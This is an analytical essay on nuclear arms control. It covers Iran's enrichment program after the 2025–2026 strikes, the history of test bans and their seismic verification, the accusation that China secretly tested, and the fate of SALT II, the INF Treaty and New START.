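CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program* assesses that the strikes wrecked the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and destroyed the facilities at Isfahan for turning uranium into metal. But Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% at the time of the attack, and nobody outside Iran has been able to establish what happened to it. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It has since allowed visits to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. The UN sanctions returned in September.

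### "Zero enrichment" and the war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held three rounds of talks in February 2026, in Oman and then Geneva, with a US aircraft carrier offshore. The CSIS account shows that the central US demand was unclear. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said after the second round that the Americans had not asked for "zero enrichment". Days later Witkoff described zero enrichment as Trump's red line and said Iran had crossed it. Trump said "I say no enrichment" on 27 February.

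Iran had made no serious effort to repair its main plants since the previous June, so the dispute was mostly about whether it would renounce enrichment in future. Araghchi insisted that Iran had a right to enrich and would not give it up. The two sides were somewhat closer on the stockpile. Iran's atomic energy chief had suggested diluting the 60% uranium and readmitting inspectors to the bombed sites in return for full sanctions relief. After the last round, the Omani mediators announced that Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium. However, the United States wanted the existing material sent abroad, and Iran had offered only to dilute it at home. According to Oman, both sides had agreed to send technical teams to the IAEA's headquarters the following Monday.

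The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in a much larger operation than the one in 2025. Trump said the aims were to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, destroy its missiles and navy, and weaken its allied armed groups, and he urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Israel struck Iran's leaders. Enforcing a nuclear limit was now one aim among several, and Iran could no longer expect that giving up enrichment would end the attacks.

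Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, an essential route for oil exports. In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum meant to end the war. It required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, and waived sanctions without permanently ending them, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The uranium was to be diluted in Iran under IAEA supervision, and AzerNEWS's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) reported that the parties had 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. They did not reach one. In early September the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan.

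The United States then softened its demand again, at least in words. In October Vice President JD Vance asked for a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) notes that it was not clear what he meant, but a reduction is a weaker demand than zero enrichment. On 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to concentrate on domestic matters, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

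### The uranium that inspectors cannot find

The IAEA has not verified the stockpile since June 2025. In September 2026 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission still put it at 440 kg, enough for more than 10 nuclear devices, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran has several tons of nuclear material outside IAEA's scope*. Much of it is probably in tunnels at Isfahan. Trump considered sending troops to seize the uranium but rejected the plan as "too risky", according to ANI's *Trump Rejected Risky Iran Nuclear Seizure Plan* (2026).

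On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, the first time it had done so in 20 years. Russia and China voted against the move and can veto any new penalty. In a report to the board on 13 November, the IAEA described regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and asked for access as soon as possible. The agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

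Iran has told the IAEA that it cannot discuss inspections while Trump is threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran says it will resume them when conditions allow. The IAEA calls the lack of information a proliferation concern that needs fixing urgently.

### What late enforcement achieved

Supporters of the strikes can argue that force achieved what two decades of resolutions had not. Before June 2025 Iran was producing uranium enriched to 60% every month in two large plants, and afterwards neither plant was working. CSIS judged that the attacks may have significantly reduced the short-term risk of an Iranian bomb. Iran has not tested or declared a weapon, despite threatening to reconsider its policy. Trump said in November 2026 that he would carry out the strikes again because "long term, it's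 the only answer".

It is harder to see what the war gained in bargaining. The June memorandum's minimum term was diluting the uranium inside Iran, close to what Iran's atomic energy chief had floated in February, before the war. Washington promised less sanctions relief than he had asked for, so the war may have reduced what Washington had to concede. But Iran has not allowed the inspections needed to carry out the memorandum.

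Critics answer that the strikes destroyed buildings but left the most dangerous material. Uranium at 60% has already had nearly all the enrichment needed for weapons-grade material, so a small hidden plant could finish enriching it, which is why the uninspected site at Isfahan is worrying. Before the strikes, the IAEA could state Iran's stock to within a kilogram. The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich, but they also led Iran to shut out the inspectors who would detect a new attempt.

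The strikes may also have increased Iran's motive to build a bomb. Levite and Dalton think Iranian leaders could reasonably conclude that stopping short of a bomb left them open to attack, especially when they compare themselves with North Korea. The two consider it debatable whether Iran would have stayed at the threshold if nobody had bombed it. If it would have, the strikes ended a tolerable situation, but if it was about to build a weapon, they delayed it, though nobody can yet say by how much.

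Waiting made force less effective. In September 2012 Iran had roughly 100 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%. By June 2025 it had over 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which it could move by truck and bury. An attack in 2012 would have left less material behind, although it might also have led Iran to leave the NPT before the 2015 deal. That deal led to the inspected removal of nearly all of Iran's enriched uranium, which neither bombing campaign has achieved.

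## Limits on nuclear tests, from 150 kilotons to zero

The limits on Iran's enrichment moved back and forth for two decades, but since 1963 governments have only tightened the limit on nuclear test explosions. They first confined tests to underground sites, then capped them at 150 kilotons, and finally negotiated a treaty to ban them altogether. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.) That treaty has never entered into force, yet only North Korea has openly exploded a nuclear device in this century.

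### The moratorium of 1958 and the treaty of 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* calls this moratorium the first nuclear test agreement, but it had no binding treaty and no inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb two months later.

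At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a device in the atmosphere on 1 September. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks later. Within two months of its first test, the Soviet Union had set off the largest bomb in history, of about 50 megatons. A test series like that takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers had almost certainly begun while their government was still observing the moratorium.

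The three governments tried again for a complete ban but could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which could be mistaken for earthquakes. A participant in later talks recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that underground testing of any size remained legal and continued intensively. The line between tests above and below ground was easy to recognise and the three signatories kept to it, but the treaty did more to reduce fallout than to slow weapons development.

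### The limit of 150 kilotons

In July 1974 US President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), they had failed to agree on limiting missiles and wanted their summit to produce some other agreement. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. His secretary of state raised the figure to 150 after learning overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower.

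Seismologists could have monitored any of these limits. The Americans probably chose 150 kilotons because it disrupted their own weapons programme least. The United States could no longer conduct very large tests in Nevada because they damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had a remote site in the Arctic.

The limit applied only from the spring of 1976, and both sides could test bigger warheads until then. The director of a US weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had supplied enough data for the next generation of missile warheads. The treaty also excused one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, a provision known as the "whoops" clause. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to single explosions for purposes such as excavation, which a government might otherwise have used as cover for weapons tests.

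The US Senate did not approve either treaty until 1990. In the meantime, both governments said they were complying, and together they conducted about 500 underground explosions.

### Why Soviet tests looked too large

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which compress the rock as they pass through it, much as sound compresses air. Seismic stations thousands of kilometres away record them, and analysts average the readings into a magnitude. They then work out the yield, meaning the energy released, from a formula fitted to explosions of known size:

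M = A + B log q + bias

Here M is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants. The bias term corrects for the rock beneath the test site. The rock under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the wave, while the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and transmits the wave well, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. American analysts had fitted their formula to tests in Nevada and to French tests in the Sahara, where the rock is also absorbent. They had known about the problem since 1965, when the formula gave 300 kilotons for an American test in Alaska whose actual yield was 80.

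Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in the bias term produces a large error in the estimated yield. Suppose B is 0.8 and the correct bias is 0.4. An analyst who ignores the bias will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.8), or about 3.2, and read a 150-kiloton test as roughly 470 kilotons. An analyst who corrects for only half the bias will still read it as about 270 kilotons.

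The US Air Force's monitoring centre made an error of this kind. In 1976 it began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit, and the Carter administration protested privately to Moscow. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, so that the centre would be unlikely to underestimate a Soviet test. From 1981 to 1990 the US repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed these incorrect charges on the failure to allow properly for geology.

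Officials also misused the random error in the estimates. They described the method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300. However, a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or lower, and a government that cheated could not choose the direction of the error. After correction using the best estimate of the bias, a few Soviet tests still measured above the limit, but no more than chance would produce if all of them were legal. About as many American tests measured above it by the same methods.

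Van der Vink and Paine argue that the real dispute was over whether to stop testing, and that officials who wanted to continue had a motive to call seismology inadequate. Paine had a stake in the argument because he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But a former Pentagon official said much the same in 1988, soon after leaving the Reagan administration. He said opponents of a test ban welcomed time spent on monitoring methods that would be useless for enforcing one.

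### The joint experiment of 1988

He meant CORRTEX, the method President Reagan preferred to seismology. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. The technicians measure how fast the cable shortens to get the speed of the shock wave, then use that speed to calculate the yield. This works only if the testing country lets them in beforehand, so it can't detect a secret test.

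Specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987, and the governments decided to settle the argument by experiment, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Each country would explode one device at its own test site while scientists from both countries measured the explosion. The first explosion took place in Nevada in August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

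In Nevada, CORRTEX measured a yield of about 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation of the 150-kiloton limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations measured 140, the planned yield, according to the Soviet news agency TASS, which played up the story. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty. A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) nevertheless concluded that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective.

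More usefully, the experiment gave each side a measured explosion at the other's test site, which it could use to check its seismic formula. The Soviet Union also gave the United States the yields of five past tests. In February 1990 the administration of George H.W. Bush stopped calling Soviet violations "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed new verification rules that June, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2024) credits the experiments with leading to ratification on 11 December 1990. By then the Soviet Union had conducted its last test, on 24 October.

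### How the nuclear powers arrived at zero

Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests for 19 months from August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent, but Reagan declined to join. In 1989 two Soviet tests leaked radioactive material into the air, and a protest movement in Kazakhstan demanded the closure of the test site there. The site closed in 1991, and that October Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium on testing. France suspended its own tests in April 1992.

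In September 1992 the US Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on testing. Congress also allowed at most 15 further tests and barred all testing after 1996 unless another country was still testing. The United States conducted none of the 15. Its 1,054th and last test, Divider, took place that same September (Losey 2025, *Experts*).

Negotiators then had to decide what a complete ban would cover. Several nuclear powers wanted an exemption for small experiments, and each preferred one that suited its own laboratories. The United States considered allowing explosions equivalent to about two kilograms of TNT, while Russia and France reportedly wanted limits ranging from tonnes to hundreds of tonnes. None could give a reason for its figure that the others had to accept. In August 1995 France and the United States both endorsed a limit of zero, and the others eventually agreed.

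Zero was a focal point, like "no gas" in the Second World War. It also avoided the arguments about measurement that numerical limits lead to, as the 150-kiloton limit had for 14 years. Under a total ban, a government that detects an explosion needs to establish only that it was nuclear and who caused it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, therefore bans any nuclear explosion, whatever its size or purpose.

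### Where zero is still unclear

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. Under the zero-yield standard, which the United States has long championed, no experiment may produce a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes, on average, at least one more to split. A "subcritical" experiment stays below that point. American scientists conduct such experiments in tunnels in Nevada, using explosives on small amounts of plutonium (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). A "hydronuclear" test goes slightly past that point and may release less nuclear energy than the chemical explosive does. Someone outside the tunnel would struggle to tell the two apart, especially if the experiment takes place inside a sealed steel vessel.

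Analysts disagree about whether other governments share the American reading of the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) says that all five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT do. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, write that the treaty lacks an agreed definition and that zero yield is in practice more a political distinction than a technical one. Both can be right if the negotiators reached an understanding but left it out of the text. The omission would still make it easier for a government to change its reading later.

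A limit of zero is therefore less arbitrary than any other limit but harder to verify. That difficulty matters less if the tests that escape detection are of little use. According to a 2012 study by the US National Academies, summarised in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), explosions under 100 tonnes could help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, while explosions between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help a country improve its warhead designs.

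### The monitoring network and its record

The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network that monitors the ground, oceans and atmosphere for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. In February 2026, 307 of the network's 337 planned facilities were operating, according to the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd (2026). The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more anywhere. Near known test sites it may identify much smaller ones, because analysts can compare a new signal with those of past explosions.

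In May 1998, when the network had barely begun, seismic stations around the world recorded India's first round of tests and both of Pakistan's. They did not detect two explosions of under a kiloton that India said it set off on 13 May. The network has since detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, in 2006, which was also under a kiloton. Two weeks after that test, a station in Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon, but no station found any after the second test, in 2009. The network can also dispel rumours. Rudaw reported that Floyd rejected social media claims that two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests.

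All three governments announced their tests, so this record is less useful for judging whether the network would catch a small test that a country tried to hide. Inspectors could visit a suspicious site at short notice, but only once the treaty enters into force.

### A treaty that never entered into force

The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States was the first to sign, but in October 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority for approval. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, opponents argued that the treaty would hinder modernisation of the American arsenal and that adversaries would cheat undetected. No president has asked the Senate to vote again.

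The United States continued to observe the ban. Under international law, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. In September 2016, the five permanent members of the Security Council stated publicly that a nuclear test would defeat the purpose of the test ban treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026).

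Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. It remained a signatory and said it would test only if the United States did so first. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that Moscow blames the United States for the treaty's failure to enter into force. The revocation had little immediate effect on testing, but it meant that one of the two largest nuclear powers no longer fully accepted the ban.

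### Trump's order and the charges against Russia and China

On 29 October 2025 Trump posted that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy tests the weapons and already tests them in many ways. People disagreed about whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. His defence secretary praised "resuming testing". His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests were "non-critical explosions", which would test parts of a weapon without a nuclear explosion, and that Nevadans should not expect a mushroom cloud.

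Trump told *60 Minutes* that Russia and China were testing deep underground and that "we're gonna test also", according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. But "testing" was vague enough that ordinary laboratory work could satisfy his order, so his officials could avoid an explosion without openly contradicting him.

In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" conducting low-yield tests. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had exploded a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 and was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. His colleague Christopher Yeaw later said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. China called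 the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia has also denied testing.

Independent seismologists could not determine what caused the event. The CTBTO had recorded two events 12 seconds apart, far below the size at which it can identify a cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, found that the balance of wave types was consistent with an explosion, but only one station had a good recording and a small earthquake could look the same. Rodgers and Bermudez saw no significant change between satellite images of one group of tunnels at Lop Nur taken in March 2020 and three days after the event. China's ten known tests at Lop Nur from 1990 to 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami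 Work Group (2026), so even the weakest produced waves more than 100 times as large as those from this event.

DiNanno said China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. NORSAR's head of seismology estimated that a magnitude of 2.75 would normally correspond to tens of tonnes of TNT, but that a blast in a cavity could produce the same magnitude with a yield of hundreds of tonnes or even a kiloton. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suitable for decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. Liang points out that China conducted its known tests there in granite and other rock, where a cavity reduces the apparent yield by a factor of only 20 to 40, compared with up to 70 in salt.

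The public evidence does not prove that China tested. American intelligence may have more, but Yeaw declined to say. Washington's mistaken charges in the 1980s are a reason to be careful about new ones based on seismic data. But China has done little to make checking easier. Newsday reported Yeaw as saying that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada test site.

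By late September 2026 the United States had not resumed nuclear explosions, and Trump had not repeated his statement that it would. On 30 September the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests, the kind NNSA (2026) said China had conducted. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported that in early October the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

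Rodgers and Bermudez also recommend such visits. If the administration insists on testing, they would prefer an agreement permitting monitored explosions below perhaps 500 tonnes over unrestrained secret testing. That limit would be close to the smallest explosion the network can detect, but it would again be arbitrary and again lead to disputes over measurement. It would also permit explosions that the National Academies estimate are large enough to help improve warheads.

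### Why governments have refrained from testing

The simplest explanation is that the major powers no longer needed to test. The United States had conducted over 1,000 tests and the Soviet Union 715, and computer simulations and subcritical experiments could provide much of the information that further explosions would have. China stopped last, in 1996, after its designers had finished testing a warhead small enough for a mobile missile, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*. In 1961, by contrast, the Soviet Union had new weapons it wanted to test.

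This explains the timing well, but it explains China's conduct since then less well. China has conducted only 45 known tests. Its arsenal has grown from around 200 warheads in 2019 to about 600, and it would learn more from each new test than the United States would. If need alone determined whether countries test, China should have been the first major power to resume testing openly, but it has not done so.

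In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), Floyd credits monitoring for the fall from more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the 50 years before the treaty to fewer than a dozen announced in the 30 years since. But the major powers stopped testing before his organisation had built its network, and India, Pakistan and North Korea tested knowing that the world would find out. Monitoring better explains why the restraint has lasted than why it began. Weitz describes the national moratoria as unilateral but reciprocal, with each government relying on monitoring data about the others. A government that can see that its rivals have not conducted large tests has less reason to do what the Soviet Union did before 1961 and prepare its own.

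Stigma has probably helped too, although it did not stop North Korea. India and Pakistan faced sanctions after testing in 1998 and have not tested since, even though neither has signed the treaty. DiNanno said China concealed its explosions because it knew they violated its commitments. If he is right, the ban did not stop China from testing but kept the tests small and secret, which limited what China could learn from them.

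## Limits on deployed nuclear weapons that lapsed or were abandoned

The United States and Russia still broadly observe the ban on nuclear tests, but they no longer have any agreed limit on the nuclear weapons they deploy. The United States openly exceeded one such limit in 1986, withdrew from another in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, and let the last one expire in 2026.

### SALT II and the 131st bomber

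President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, the second treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in June 1979. Among other limits, it allowed each side a combined total of 1,320 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles and bombers armed with cruise missiles. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the US Senate never voted on the treaty. Carter decided to observe it as long as the Soviet Union did. Reagan had campaigned against SALT II but continued this policy. Reagan (1986) recalled in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that he had promised in 1982 not to "undercut" the treaty if the Soviet Union "exercised equal restraint". Each government therefore judged whether the other was complying.

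For a time the United States gave up weapons to keep the promise. In 1985 Reagan had the submarine *Sam Rayburn* dismantled to make room for a newer one, which he described as going "the extra mile" (Reagan Library, 1986). On 27 May 1986 he announced that he would retire two more submarines and stay within the limit for some months, but that future American forces would depend on the Soviet threat and not on SALT standards. His reasons, quoted in the State Department's published records, were that the United States had never ratified the treaty, that it would have expired by then anyway, and that the Soviet Union had violated it.

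Reagan had known about the first of these problems when he made his promise, so the third mattered most. The main charge concerned the Soviet SS-25 missile. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile, and the Soviet Union had already declared a different missile as its new type. It described the SS-25 as a modernised version of an old missile, which the treaty permitted if features such as size and payload changed by no more than 5%. American analysts concluded that the payload had changed by more than that.

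The White House planned its own breach carefully. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*, Poindexter reminded Reagan that he had asked for advance notice of any step past the limit so that he could control the timing. The United States had 1,190 missiles with multiple warheads, so 130 bombers with cruise missiles brought it exactly to the limit of 1,320. The 131st bomber landed at an air base in Texas on 28 November 1986, the day after Thanksgiving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*. The Defense Department made the announcement instead of the White House, as Poindexter had advised in a later memo, to reinforce the position that Reagan was only carrying out his decision of May.

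The Los Angeles Times reported that Mikhail Gorbachev called the move a "major mistake" that would make new agreements harder to negotiate. He was wrong, since he and Reagan signed a more ambitious treaty a year later.

### The 1987 treaty and the range of one missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The limit of zero was a focal point, but the edges of the banned range were arbitrary, and nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it. The treaty's inspections also ended in 2001, as planned.

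The treaty ended in a dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, publicly explained how Russia had hidden the missile's range. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for use elsewhere, such as on ships. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. Russia replied that the missile could fly no further than 480 km. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile container near Moscow, but the display could not settle how far the missile could fly.

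According to the United States, the flight tests began in 2008. US officials raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, but the Kremlin denied it. Russia had begun deploying the missile by early 2017. In December 2018 the Trump administration gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, and the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. It left more than five years after American officials first confronted Russia. Counting from the first test gives eleven years, but that overstates the delay because the early tests looked legal.

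The United States had few attractive options. Leaving the treaty would free Russia to deploy the missile openly, European allies wanted to save the treaty, and the United States had no similar missile ready. It eventually left partly because of Russia's violation, but Trump also complained that China, which had never joined, was building missiles that the treaty prohibited the United States from having.

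Early in 2019 President Putin said that Russia would not deploy ground-launched intermediate-range missiles unless the United States did so first. American officials held that Russia had already deployed them. In 2024 the United States sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines for exercises, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by this limit, and blamed American deployments. Russia has since stationed the Oreshnik in Belarus, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

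*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that images of debris published early in 2026 confirmed that Russia had fired the 9M729 in the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian officials said in October 2025 that one had flown more than 1,200 km. If so, the 480 km range Russia had claimed was false.

### New START, from inspections to expiry

New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The warhead cap was nearly 30% below the previous cap from 2002, according to AFP's *End of nuclear treaty marks changing times for world powers* (2026). Each side could also have 100 undeployed launchers, a limit meant to prevent either from expanding its forces quickly. Both countries met the limits by the 2018 deadline. They exchanged data and notified each other of changes, and each could inspect the other's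 bases up to 18 times a year.

New START was to last ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. In 2020 Donald Trump offered a shorter extension if Russia accepted new verification and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused those terms. Joe Biden agreed to the full five years two weeks after taking office. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred inspectors from its sites, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States.

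In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw on three months' notice but did not mention suspension. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that Putin set conditions for returning that had little to do with the treaty, including an end to American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. But Russia said it would stay within the treaty's numerical limits.

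Nobody outside Russia could then confirm that Russia was within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Its last declaration, for September 2022, reported 1,549. In a report on 2024, quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, the State Department concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limit, but said that it "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year.

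In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States "acts in a similar spirit", according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The offer did not include verification. Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but his government gave no formal answer before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The day after the treaty expired, the State Department's DiNanno called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate", as RFE/RL reported, and Yeaw rejected the Russian offer and called New START a "bad deal".

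Russian officials said Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. In July, deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov accused Washington of choosing an arms race by refusing to do the same, Vedomosti (2026) reported.

Outside estimates now have to replace declarations of deployed warheads. As of March 2026, Kristensen and colleagues put Russia's deployed strategic warheads at about 1,796, including some 200 stored at bomber bases, which New START would not have counted as deployed. The other 1,596, on missiles, would be slightly over the treaty's limit of 1,550, although the researchers say Russia appears to be within it. The 3% difference is too small for an outside estimate to settle. In a companion article, *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate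 that the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads, including roughly 100 shorter-range bombs in Europe that New START did not cover.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Shenzhen to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). According to Kommersant, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said on 5 December that reviving the old agreements would hardly be useful because Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals.

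### Open exit and quiet redefinition

Openly abandoning an arms limit ends it, but a secret breach or a strained reading of the terms can leave only one side restrained. When the United States exceeded the SALT II limit, the date, the aircraft and the official reasons were public, so the Soviet Union could decide how to respond. Russia, by contrast, denied that its 9M729 missile violated the INF Treaty, and other governments argued for years about whether it did. During that time Russia had the missile, while the treaty still kept the United States from building one.

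The difference is less sharp in practice, because governments that openly abandon a limit also try to make the step look small. In 1985, more than a year before the 131st bomber, the Soviet news agency TASS complained that the United States was "crawling" out of SALT II instead of renouncing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. TASS was partly right, since the Reagan administration spent its last six months within the limit speaking of "technical observance" of a treaty it had already rejected.

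Russia's suspension of New START was more damaging. Russia announced it openly and kept the limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, but removed the means of checking it. The United States then had to rely largely on Putin's word and its own satellites to judge whether Russia was staying within the limit.

Letting New START expire took even less effort than leaving SALT II. The treaty could not be extended a second time, so keeping a binding limit would have required a new treaty and approval by two-thirds of the Senate. Trump could praise Putin's offer and still let the treaty expire.

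### Visible breaches without a remedy

Some members of the House Armed Services Committee argued in 2023 that arms agreements that "cannot be enforced" do nothing for American security. The three cases give them some support. American charges over the SS-25 and the 9M729 did not bring the other side back into compliance. The main penalty in a treaty between two nuclear powers is that the injured side may stop complying too, which also frees the offender from the limit. That is a reasonable response to a large violation, but if Russia exceeded the 1,550-warhead limit by a few warheads in 2024, the United States had no good reason to give up the whole limit.

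But these cases are a poor test of inspections, because inspectors were absent from most of them. SALT II relied on satellites and other national intelligence, INF inspections had ended seven years before the first reported test of the 9M729, and New START inspections had stopped almost three years before Russia suspended the treaty. While New START inspections were taking place, neither government accused the other of deploying too many warheads, although Russia objected to how the United States had converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes. Inspections may not have forced anyone to respond to cheating, but they probably made small-scale cheating less tempting and spared both sides false alarms like the American charges over Soviet nuclear tests in the 1980s.

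### What the limits did while they lasted

The INF Treaty has the strongest record. It removed a class of missiles from Europe, some of which could have reached their targets within about ten minutes, and the missiles destroyed under it were not rebuilt after it ended. SALT II achieved less because it capped forces that were already enormous. Still, the United States kept to SALT II's limits for seven years though it had no legal duty to, and Reagan dismantled submarines to stay under a limit he disliked.

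The extent to which New START restrained either side is harder to judge. The Federation of American Scientists credits both the treaty and the two countries' modernisation plans for the reductions of the past 15 years, and a limit that matches existing plans is easy to keep. However, each government assumed in its plans that the other would stay within the limit. The federation estimates that if both loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry, the two arsenals could nearly double.

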